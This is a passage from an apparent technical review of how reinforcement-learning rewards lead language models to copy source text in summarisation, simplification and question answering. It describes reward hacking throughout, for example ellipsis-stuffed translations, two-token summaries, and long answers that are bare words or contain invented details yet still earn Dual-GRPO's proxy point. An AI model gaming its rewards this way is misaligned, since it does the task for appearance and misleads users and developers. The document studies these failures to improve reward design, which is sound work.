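Pham and colleagues accept that some applications need verbatim quotation and say that ordinary faithfulness rewards already produce it. That seems to overstate what those rewards achieve. A good quoting system also has to choose the right text and quote enough of it, and although their Qwen model copied more, its answers contained far fewer of the facts needed to answer the questions.

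Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, propose a reward that takes relevance into account. They studied copying in the reasoning that models write before an answer, using arithmetic problems hidden in long texts. Correct solutions copied more from the statements needed to solve the problem and less from the filler. Their reward is

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+\alpha O_{\text{key}}-\beta O_{\text{other}},$$

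where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. $O_{\text{key}}$ and $O_{\text{other}}$ measure how much of the reasoning matches the relevant and irrelevant parts of the source, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights.

This raised average scores on five benchmarks by up to 4.6 points compared with rewarding only correct answers. The result concerns reasoning rather than the text a user reads, but it supports the view that copying is useful when the copied text is relevant.

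Applying the idea to long answers would require labels for the relevant text. Fang and colleagues got these labels for ordinary documents by choosing one to three short sections and then generating a question those sections could answer. This works less well for summarisation, where the important material may be spread throughout the document.

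## Copying under the rewards used for summarisation and simplification

Researchers noticed copying in summarisation well before GRPO existed. The experiments from 2019 to 2023 used much weaker models than today's, so their exact rates of copying may not apply to current models. They remain useful because they cover several kinds of reward and include direct measurements of copying.

### Summaries trained on human preferences

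In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers saw four summaries of a text and chose the best. The researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these choices, then trained the GPT-2 model against it using PPO with a KL penalty.

The policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It copied selectively. Overall, 28.3% of its Reddit summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did so when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "so". But the untrained model also skipped these openings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward.

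The models may have copied because it was the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but their instructions didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit posts and 29 for news. A version that first learned to imitate human summaries copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

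Ziegler and colleagues also blame labelling habits. Copying is easy to spot, so a labeller in a hurry could use it as a sign of accuracy. New labels arrived continuously during training, which made quality control difficult. As evidence of a problem, the researchers cite labellers' preference for the copying model's summaries over human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Labellers even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

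Later work weakens this argument for news. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers closely, and these labellers also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human summaries. In the 20 cases with the strongest preferences, 13 human summaries omitted a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article, so the labellers' choices were reasonable. However, the same labellers gave copied openings of Reddit posts low ratings, which makes the Reddit results better evidence of a bad labelling habit.

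### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead of continuously. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and sent them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The policies were larger, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, and all started from a model trained to imitate human summaries.

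To measure copying, the researchers found the longest sequence of word pairs that appeared in the same order in the summary and the source. They divided its length by the number of word pairs in the summary.

| Model | Overlap, Reddit posts | Overlap, news |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, supervised | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| 1.3 billion, human feedback | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| 6.7 billion, supervised | 48.9% | 56.9% |
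| 6.7 billion, human feedback | 46.0% | 51.2% |

Training on preferences made the smaller model copy slightly more and the larger one slightly less. Better labelling may have helped limit copying, but the supervised start was probably more important. In the 2019 experiments, the supervised start cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6% without any improvement in labelling. The labellers still preferred the copying model to the version with a supervised start in 80% of comparisons on those posts, so the supervised start seems to have limited how far the policy moved towards copying without removing the incentive to copy.

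Careful judges also leaned slightly towards copying. Given two summaries of a Reddit post from the smaller supervised model, labellers chose the one with more copying 58.0% of the time, and the researchers did so 62.3% of the time. On news, the labellers showed no such preference (49.6%). A mild preference for copied text is therefore not always a sign of carelessness, and may arise because a weak model makes fewer mistakes when it copies.

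Stiennon and colleagues also found flaws in the learned reward. Their larger reward model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. They also trained policies with different KL penalties against an earlier reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavy optimisation the predicted reward kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

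### Coverage, density and novel n-grams

Word-pair overlap is one of several measures of copying. Two others are coverage and density. If a summary has $|S|$ words and shares fragments $f$ with the source, each $|f|$ words long, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|,\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of a summary's words that come from the source, while density gives extra weight to long fragments. Suppose a 20-word summary shares ten words with an article. Its coverage is 0.5 however those words are arranged. Its density is also 0.5 if the words are all separate, but 5 if they form a single run. Copy share, with its five-word minimum, is 0 in the first arrangement and 0.5 in the second.

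An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words, and a novel n-gram is one that doesn't appear in the source. A summary that rearranges the source's vocabulary has few novel single words but many novel four-word sequences. High coverage alone is therefore weak evidence of copying.

### Rewards for summaries that follow from the article

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a reward closer to the ones that Pham and colleagues study. A faithfulness checker estimated the probability that a whole summary followed from its article. The policy started from a supervised summariser, and its reward was

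$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{supported})+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SL}}}{\pi_\theta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{SL}}$ is the supervised model and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The table shows results for an 11-billion-parameter model on XSum. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per model.

| Measure | Supervised | Strong penalty ($\alpha=0.2$) | Weak penalty ($\alpha=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
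| Accepted by the checker | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Rated as supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Rated as salient | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The two trained models also used different sampling temperatures, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference between them.

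Density stayed below 1, so the models did not copy long passages, but they did leave out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the checker changed its verdict on a summary during training with the strong penalty. In 27 cases, the model had dropped a detail, such as the words "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a sentence about two arrests. In 13, it had replaced something specific with a broader description.

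The loss of useful information is harder to judge. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 45.3 to 41.8 with the weak penalty. But raters found that only 23.6% of the human-written summaries were supported by the articles, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that useful information was lost. Raters also judged the trained models' summaries more salient, so the training seems to have removed details without removing what raters considered important.

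The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did worse. Under the strong-penalty settings, its summaries shrank to half the length of the human-written ones. A penalty that keeps a capable summariser from deteriorating may therefore not work for a weaker one.

The checker also accepted far more summaries than the raters did. It accepted 94.7% of those from the weak-penalty model, while raters considered only 56.6% supported. Still, training raised both figures by about 30 points, so the summaries did become more faithful.

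### Separating faithfulness from copying

A model can become more faithful just by copying more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) estimated this effect in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They sorted training examples into four groups by coverage and trained a separate model on each. None of the models had special training in faithfulness, so together they show how faithfulness changes with copying. The researchers then compared other methods with this trade-off curve at the same level of coverage.

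The table gives their results on Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Three people judged each of 200 outputs per model. The last column was calculated for this report by linear interpolation between the four group models' results.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Distance from the curve, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | 0 |
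| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | 0 |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | 0 |
| Group with most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | 0 |
| Ordinary training on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | −0.6 |
| Dependency Arc Entailment | 78.2% | 86.3% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 68.4% | 86.0% | +2.2 |

Two earlier methods were designed to improve faithfulness by filtering the training data. Loss Truncation discards examples to which the model assigns low probability, and Dependency Arc Entailment trains only on words that an automatic checker marks as supported by the source. Both made outputs more faithful than ordinary training did, but not more faithful than control models that copied as much. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from extra copying.

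That conclusion seems too strong for Gigaword. Loss Truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points, while the curve rises by only about 0.6 points over the same increase in coverage, so most of the gain came from closing the gap between ordinary training and the curve. The results do show that a developer could have produced summaries at least as faithful, at the same coverage, by choosing training examples with more copying.

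The selector did better by taking one output from each of the four group models and choosing the one with the least copying that a trained checker still judged faithful. With human judgements in place of the checker, this kind of selection reached 98.0% faithfulness with only 63.6% coverage. A few candidates therefore often included a faithful headline in the model's own words, which GRPO could reinforce.

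With the entailment reward and the weak penalty, coverage rose by 6 points and the share of summaries that raters considered supported rose by 29 points. Even on the steepest part of the Gigaword curve, 6 points of coverage correspond to fewer than 5 points of faithfulness. XSum is a different task and would need its own curve, but copying is unlikely to explain most of the 29-point gain.

### How a learned reward comes to favour bad text

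Pang and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. People may label some bad outputs as good, as in the Sudoku experiment with mislabelled grids. A feature unrelated to quality may happen to accompany good outputs. Or the policy may start producing outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, which makes the reward model's scores for them unreliable.

They found an accidental correlation of this kind in translation. Experts had marked errors in a set of translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") were in passages without errors. A reward model trained on these labels gave ellipses nearly the maximum score. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis, and the translations matched human ones less closely than before.

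Reinforcement learning can also lead a summariser to produce outputs unlike any its reward model was trained on. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser to write a summary that was faithful to every article in a group. The reward came from a faithfulness classifier that was right on 79% of test examples. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long, so it had no examples of how to score shorter ones. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs had at most two tokens.

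These outputs were as short as "Comedy clubs.", so very short summaries alone don't reveal which flaw in the training caused them.

The copying in the 2019 experiments could have come from labellers rewarding copying for its own sake, from labellers rewarding accuracy, or from both. The first is a labelling error that better supervision can correct. But copied text was also more accurate, so even careful labels would have been correlated with copying. To remove this second incentive, the training data would need accurate summaries in the model's own words, or labellers would need to count copying as a fault.

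### Checks in recent summarisation studies

Newer studies sometimes look for reward hacking, but not always for copying. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to summarise several documents at once. A larger model listed the main topics of each document and of the summary, and one reward measured how well these topics matched. A second favoured a target length.

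A model could exploit this reward by repeating topic words. Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found none that did this, so the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. The check did not cover copying, though, and a summary made of one sentence copied from each document could also match the topics well.

The same study found that copying could inflate scores on a faithfulness measure even without reinforcement learning. The measure, which compares summaries with their sources sentence by sentence, sometimes scored an untrained model's outputs above human-written summaries because those outputs closely followed the first paragraph of the source. The researchers considered the measure unsuitable for summaries that should combine several documents.

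Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, found a different problem at LinkedIn. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to condense a member's profile and job searches into a short description. A larger model then used the description to predict which jobs the member would apply for, and the reward depended on how good the predictions were. Without a limit, the descriptions quickly grew longer, because longer text is more likely to include something useful. Asking for brevity in the prompt slowed the growth, and a length penalty kept them at about 150 tokens.

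Summaries got shorter when models were rewarded for avoiding unsupported statements, while these descriptions got longer when models were rewarded for including useful information. A length penalty can correct the increase, but it doesn't determine whether the model copies the remaining text or writes its own.

### Why unchanged text can score well in simplification

A simplified sentence usually keeps most of the original words, whereas a summary leaves out most of its source. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that 73% of the words in one set of human simplifications came from the source, compared with 83% in sets taken from Wikipedia. High coverage is therefore normal even in good simplifications and doesn't by itself show that a model copies too much.

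It also encourages copying in a model that learns by imitation. A model trained on these examples often repeated the source or made only trivial changes. In this case supervised learning caused the copying, and Zhang and Lapata used reinforcement learning to try to reduce it.

### How SARI scores a simplification

Much of their reward is based on SARI, a measure that Xu, Napoles and colleagues (2016) introduced. SARI compares an output with both the source and a human simplification, called the reference. It gives credit for three things:

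- keeping source words that the reference also keeps
- adding words that are in the reference but not in the source
- deleting source words that the reference also leaves out

Suppose the source is "The physician commenced treatment immediately" and the reference is "The doctor started treatment immediately". SARI, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100, is the average of three scores, for what the model keeps, adds and deletes. The scores for keeping and adding are each the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's choices that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's choices that the model made). The deletion score is usually precision alone.

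| Output | Keep | Add | Delete | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician commenced treatment immediately | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| The doctor commenced treatment immediately | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1 | 84 |
| The doctor began care at once | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 43 |

This example uses single words and one reference. The full measure also considers sequences of up to four words and can use several references.

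The unchanged sentence gets 25 points for keeping the right words. Replacing "physician" brings the score to 84, although the sentence still contains "commenced". The last output is arguably the easiest to read, but it scores only 43 because its wording differs from the reference. SARI can discourage exact copying but still favour small edits over a fuller rewrite.

The score for the unchanged sentence also depends on how 0 divided by 0 is handled, because that is the deletion precision of a sentence with no deletions. The table uses 0. Software that uses 1 would give the unchanged sentence a score of 58, higher than the full rewrite's score.

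### The first rewards for simplification

Zhang and Lapata combined three scores, each normally between 0 and 1:

$$r=r^S+0.25\,r^R+0.5\,r^F.$$

The simplicity score $r^S$ is based on SARI. The relevance score $r^R$ measures how similar the output's meaning is to the source's, using numerical representations of the two sentences. The fluency score $r^F$ is higher when a language model trained on simple sentences assigns the output a higher probability.

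Most training sentences had only one reference, often an inaccurate one that software had matched to the source. To reduce the effect of bad references, the researchers also computed SARI with the output and the reference swapped. This reversed score made up 90% of $r^S$, and ordinary SARI made up the other 10%.

In the example above, the unchanged sentence gets a simplicity score of 0.25, and the full rewrite gets 0.58. The rewrite therefore fares better under the reversed score than under ordinary SARI. The relevance score favours copying, because a sentence is perfectly similar to itself. But its weight is 0.25, so a rewrite with a similarity of 0.8 would lose only 0.05. The fluency score should also favour the rewrite, because words such as "commenced" are rare in simple sentences.

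Training started from a supervised model and introduced reinforcement learning gradually. At first, reinforcement learning applied only to words after the 24th in each sentence, while the model continued to imitate the reference for the earlier ones. Every two epochs, it was extended to three more words. The resulting system outperformed competing simplification systems on three datasets.

### Recent work on simplification

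Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used GRPO with a reward that explicitly penalises copying:

$$R=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\text{SARI}}{100}-P_{\text{copy}}\right)P_{\text{len}}.$$

The copy penalty $P_{\text{copy}}$ is 0.5 if the output is identical to the source and the reference is not, and 0 otherwise. The unchanged sentence in the example above would receive a reward of 0. If the model only dropped "The", it would avoid the penalty and receive 0.19. In a group where every other output was an exact copy, GRPO would reinforce that useless edit. The researchers also removed training pairs in which the simplification was nearly identical to the source, and this may have discouraged copying as much as the penalty did.

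Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model often failed to stop writing, and the extra text frequently raised SARI because it was more likely to include words from the reference. The length factor $P_{\text{len}}$ addressed this by sharply reducing the reward when an output was more than five words longer than the reference. During training, the share of outputs long enough to trigger the reduction fell from almost 50% to between 0% and 5%.

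The model's SARI score on expert-written Catalan simplifications rose from 43.3 to 44.5 after training on English examples. Training on machine-translated Catalan or Spanish examples didn't significantly improve that score. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues ran the training once per language and always included the copy penalty, so their results can't show whether the penalty was needed. SARI scores also don't show how much of the source the model kept unnecessarily.

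*Right at My Level* (2026) describes a GRPO method that rewards a text for suiting a particular reader. Its vocabulary score is the share of content words at or below the reader's level. The vocabulary reward is the output's score minus the source's, so an unchanged text earns 0. The method also rewards preserving meaning and writing coherently, and an unchanged text would probably do well on both. Whether the total reward discourages copying therefore depends on how these parts are weighted.

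A reward of this kind doesn't need a reference that shares most of its words with the source. *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that uses only complex sentences as training input. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier reward that penalises the distance between an output's estimated difficulty and the target level. Its own task is to rewrite advanced Russian texts for learners at beginner to lower intermediate levels. Unchanged text should score badly on difficulty when the gap is that wide, but copying a source only slightly above the target level would be penalised much less.

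There is little evidence on how much these newer systems copy. The reward designs suggest which forms of copying should be rewarded, but only measurements of the outputs can show what the policies learned. The most useful figures would be the share of outputs identical to the source and the share that change only a word or two, before and after training. Comparing these with the same figures for human simplifications would show how much of the copying was excessive.

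## Rewarding a long and a short answer together

To fix this problem, Si and colleagues have the model write a long answer as well as a short one. This method, Dual-GRPO, is the part of CANOE that they left out of their plain GRPO run. The resulting models wrote full sentences, and their long answers scored higher for faithfulness and quality than those of the original models. The reward can't fully explain this, however, because a long answer consisting only of the word "Japan" can receive as high a reward as a full sentence.

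### How the reward works

The system prompt tells the model to write its reasoning, then a long answer in complete sentences, then a concise short answer. Each part goes inside its own pair of tags. For the Super Mario question, the long answer could be "Super Mario originated from Japan." and the short one "Japan". The output can earn three points:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+R_{\text{proxy}}+R_{\text{format}}.$$

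- $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the stored answer.
- $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 if the model can recover the stored answer from its own long answer. The training software replaces the passage with the long answer, asks the question again and checks the new short answer by exact match.
- $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output contains the right tags.

Si and colleagues use the proxy reward because long answers are hard to grade by rule. They reason that if a long answer leads a reader to the right short answer, it must be faithful to the passage, easy to understand and relevant to the question. The model in training serves as the reader, so the method needs no human labels or separate judge.

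Another example group has seven outputs, all with the right tags. Three have both answers right, two have a good long answer but repeat the full sentence where the short answer belongs, and two name the wrong country in both places.

| Output | Samples | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 3 | 3 | +1.03 |
| Good long answer, full sentence as short answer | 2 | 2 | −0.17 |
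| Wrong country in both | 2 | 1 | −1.37 |

When exact match applied to the whole answer, a correct sentence had an advantage of −0.87, the same as a wrong country. Here the penalty for putting a sentence in the short answer is much smaller, and the model can avoid it by shortening only that answer.

GRPO adds up the points for the two answers and computes one advantage for the whole output, so a fault in the short answers in the middle row makes the good long answers before them slightly less likely. Si and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as giving the two answers different rewards.

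By the end of training, nearly every output earned the format point:

| Model | Accuracy | Proxy | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70.3% | 66.1% | 99.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64.1% | 63.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.5% | 76.5% | 100.0% |

A point that every output in a group earns has no effect on the advantages. The models learned the tags early, so from then on only the other two points guided training. The format check also doesn't cover the text between the tags, so a long answer of just one word passes.

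A model can exploit a reward without reaching its maximum, so the gradual rise of the other two rewards doesn't show that the training data prevented reward hacking, though Si and colleagues take it as a sign that the data did.

### Four long answers that can earn the proxy point

Suppose that the passage correctly says that Super Mario comes from Japan. Each of these long answers lets the model recover "Japan":

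| Long answer | Proxy reward | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Super Mario originated from Japan." | 1 | None |
| "Japan" | 1 | Not a sentence |
| The whole passage, copied | 1 | Nothing in the model's own words |
| "Super Mario originated from Japan, where a schoolteacher first drew him." | 1 | The schoolteacher is invented |

If the short answers and tags are also right, all four outputs earn 3 points, and the update reinforces them equally. The reward therefore doesn't ensure that the long answers are full sentences or faithful to the passage. The check misses the invented schoolteacher because it covers only the fact that answers the question, and the passage is no longer there for comparison.

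A simpler rule that accepts any long answer containing "Japan" would also accept all four. The proxy reward is stricter about clarity. "Super Mario comes from Japan, South Korea or China" contains the right name, but a reader would have to guess which country is correct.

On factual questions, the model may earn the point even if the long answer doesn't contain the short one. If the long answer were only "Super Mario is a famous character", the model could still answer "Japan" from memory. The counterfactual items largely prevent this. When the passage gives South Korea as Super Mario's origin, a model that answers from memory because the long answer is uninformative gets the question wrong.

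The reward may even slightly favour copying the whole passage. If the model reads a copy as well as it reads the original, the proxy reward should average about as much as the accuracy reward, because the model would be answering the same question from the same text. In all three models the proxy reward ended up 0.7 to 7.0 points below the accuracy reward, so copying every passage might have raised the total a little. A copy would also have fit within the output limit of 1,024 tokens, since a passage built from one triple is about 150 words long.

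### The length reward that made no difference

In early experiments, Si and colleagues added a reward based on the length of the long answer to stop the model from copying the passage. They found no significant difference in task performance and left the length reward out.

This suggests that the length reward wasn't needed to reach the reported scores, but it doesn't show whether the models copied. A copied passage is faithful, so it would do well on FaithScore, and a copied news article would also meet QualityScore's two criteria, readability and coherence. Performance could have stayed the same because the models never copied, or because they copied with and without the length reward and the scores didn't reflect it. Si and colleagues don't report copy shares or the formula for the length reward. A length limit also wouldn't prevent an answer made of one or two copied sentences.

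The published examples are somewhat reassuring. The trained Llama model simplified the Pokémon passage to one sentence of 23 words. Its longest verbatim match with the source is "with the release of Pokémon Red and Green", which gives a copy share of 35%. This is below the 50% threshold of Pham and colleagues, so the sentence counts as the model's own. The summary of the comedy club article runs to about 150 words in seven complete sentences, but checking how many of them are copied would require the article.

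### Long answers after training

The table shows scores before and after training with Dual-GRPO, as percentages.

| Model | Task | FaithScore before | FaithScore after | QualityScore before | QualityScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Summarisation (XSum) | 64.2 | 74.4 | 70.9 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Simplification (WikiLarge) | 77.1 | 84.4 | 82.9 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Question answering (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 64.9 | 39.2 | 65.5 |
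| Qwen-2.5-7B | Summarisation | 63.4 | 72.4 | 79.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Simplification | 57.8 | 86.1 | 79.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Question answering | 61.2 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 68.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Summarisation | 68.2 | 75.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Simplification | 82.3 | 91.1 | 83.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Question answering | 63.4 | 68.4 | 63.6 | 73.5 |

Every score rose. The average quality of the Llama model's answers went from 64.3 to 79.7, compared with 23.5 after plain GRPO, so the answers did not collapse into fragments. Average exact match on short answers was also higher, at 67.7% against 60.5% after plain GRPO, even though plain GRPO trained only for exact match. Writing out a long answer first may give the model another chance to work out the short one.

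It is less clear how much of the improvement over the original models came from training, because only the trained models had a system prompt instructing them to write complete sentences. This difference could matter a good deal on CLAPNQ, where the Llama model's quality score rose by 26 points. FaithScore also favours short outputs, and Si and colleagues don't report output lengths.

The comparison with SCOPE, another training method, is more impressive. SCOPE creates its own training data for a given task and teaches the model to prefer faithful outputs. Si and colleagues used it to train models on 10,000 XSum examples, the same number as their own short questions. The resulting Llama model had a FaithScore of 70.3 on XSum, while the Dual-GRPO model reached 74.4 without training on any summaries. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the scores were 68.3 and 72.4. The difference in prompts could have contributed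 here as well.

The gains also carried over to Chinese, although the training passages were short. On VCSUM, a set of Chinese meeting transcripts to summarise, the Llama model's faithfulness score, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 42.2 to 65.2. The two Qwen models gained 21.0 and 22.6 points.

In 2025, Si and colleagues presented their models as better overall than GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, both since superseded. That lead came from the short-answer tests, many of which use passages that contradict common knowledge. On all three long-form tasks, GPT-4o had higher FaithScores than the trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. It also had a higher average quality score, 92.4, than any model trained with Dual-GRPO.

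The three PhD students compared 30 pairs of outputs per task and decided each comparison by majority vote. Si and colleagues conclude that training made the Llama model more faithful while maintaining quality. They don't mention hiding from the students which model wrote each output. With only 30 pairs, chance alone could shift the result for any one task by almost 20 percentage points.

### Correct short answers inside the long ones

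A developer often can't know in advance whether a user wants a long or a short answer, so Si and colleagues used eight sets of short questions to check whether the long answers also contained the correct short ones.

| Model | Short answer contains the stored answer | Long answer contains the stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 68.2% | 72.5% |

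The long answers did better on every set, and Si and colleagues recommend showing them to users, which seems sensible. But the improvement comes partly from how the test is scored. A longer text is more likely to contain the right string, and it can pass even if it also names a wrong answer. In four of the eight sets, the passage always contains the answer, so copying it whole would score close to 100% on those sets. The original Llama model averaged 49.2%, but its prompts called for only a few words or a multiple-choice option. A fair comparison would also let that model write long answers.

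A long answer can help the reader. For example, when asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the original Qwen-2.5-7B replied that the passages didn't specify it. The trained model found a television scene in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and suggested that this might be the phrase. It then explained what the word often expresses. The explanation is useful, but the proxy reward would have been the same if the model had made it up.

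### Which data mattered

The table gives the full results of the runs in which Si and colleagues replaced one kind of training question with straightforward or factual ones.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Short answers: exact match | FaithScore | QualityScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-GRPO, all data | 67.7 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| Without multi-hop items | 63.7 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| Without inconsistent items | 64.4 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
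| Without counterfactual items | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| Plain GRPO, all data | 60.5 | N/A | 23.5 |

Removing the counterfactual items lowered exact match and FaithScore the most. Without them, the model can more often earn both the accuracy and proxy points from memory. Removing the inconsistent items lowered quality the most, although they make up only a tenth of the data. Practice at picking out the relevant passage may help with long documents. However, the differences between these runs are small enough that repeating them could change the order.

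Quality stayed above 72 in every Dual-GRPO run, so none of these three kinds of data was necessary to prevent the collapse. Something else that distinguishes Dual-GRPO from plain GRPO must prevent it. Scores rose with more data of the same kind up to about 10,000 questions, then levelled off.

### Separating the prompt, the format and the reward

Dual-GRPO differs from the plain GRPO run in three ways:

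| | Plain GRPO | Dual-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction about the answer | Be concise | Write complete sentences, then a concise answer |
| Output after the reasoning | One answer | A long answer and a short answer |
| Reward for correctness | Exact match on the only answer | Exact match on the short answer, plus the proxy reward |

Si and colleagues credit the proxy reward with the better writing because, they say, it implicitly requires answers that are easy to understand. The four Super Mario answers make this doubtful. A simpler explanation is that the model no longer had to choose between writing a full sentence and earning a reward. It could put the bare phrase in the short answer and write the long answer as it had before, since the prompt called for sentences and the reward did little to discourage them.

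An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Every run would use the same Llama model, questions and number of updates:

| Prompt and output | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short answers | None (no training) | Measure the effect of the prompt alone |
| Long and short answers | Exact match on the short answer, plus format | Test whether good writing survives without a reward for the long answer |
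| Long and short answers | The same, plus the proxy reward | Measure what the proxy reward adds |
| One answer in complete sentences | Proxy reward, plus format | Test the proxy reward without a separate short answer |
| One answer in complete sentences | Exact match, plus format | Test whether the instruction can withstand a reward for bare phrases |

If the long answers were equally good with and without the proxy reward, the separate short answer and the prompt would be enough to explain the result. If the long answers became empty or unfaithful without it, the proxy reward would explain their quality. To tell which is true, the researchers would need to repeat each run and measure not only FaithScore and QualityScore but also length, copy share and the number of grounded sentences, as Pham and colleagues define them.

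Another useful test would be to ask each model for a summary without its system prompt. The published results show that the Dual-GRPO models write well when the prompt gives them a place for a long answer, but not how they write when a user gives only a passage and an instruction.

### Tests by another group and a later variant

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) comes closest to an independent replication. It mainly studies another method for making models follow supplied passages, and compares it with several others, including CANOE. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on part of ConFiQA instead of Si and colleagues' questions. With CANOE, all three models had higher exact match on all five test sets than the untrained models given the same passages.

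The largest gains were on ConFiQA itself, where the Mistral model went from 44.0% to 90.7% on single-step questions. The Llama model gained only 3.2 points on FaithEval and 3.7 on a version of the reading test SQuAD, neither of which was part of the training. These results support the claim that CANOE improves short answers on other models and data. The tests included no summaries, simplifications or explanations, so they don't show whether CANOE improves long answers.

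In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether a document supports a claim and to explain its verdict. The model earns one point each for a correct verdict, the right format and a useful explanation. An explanation counts as useful if a Llama model without this training reaches the right verdict after reading it with the document and the claim.

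This design fixes one weakness of Dual-GRPO. The reader doesn't change during training, so it can't gradually adapt to the explanations that the trained model happens to write. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers also gave the trained model supervised training on a stronger model's explanations, which they had filtered for quality.

A useless explanation can still earn the point, because the reader has the document and may reach the right verdict without help. An explanation that only states the verdict, such as "The document does not support this claim", could also lead the reader to the right answer, much as the bare word "Japan" does under Dual-GRPO.

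## Penalties on copying and credit for each sentence

A copied sentence can earn the maximum score under both Dual-GRPO and a reward for supported sentences. Pham and colleagues tried three obvious remedies on Qwen3.5-9B: a KL penalty, a penalty on copying, and DPO. The table shows the results on ASQA, as percentages except for length.

| Training | Copy share | Words per answer | Vacuous share | Refusals | Exact match |
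|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 55.7 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 44.9 | 59.7 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

An answer counts as a refusal if every sentence in it declines to answer. All four methods increased the share of supported sentences, from 87.1% to between 90.4% and 94.6%. All four also made answers shorter and less complete.

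### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

For a given prompt, the policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

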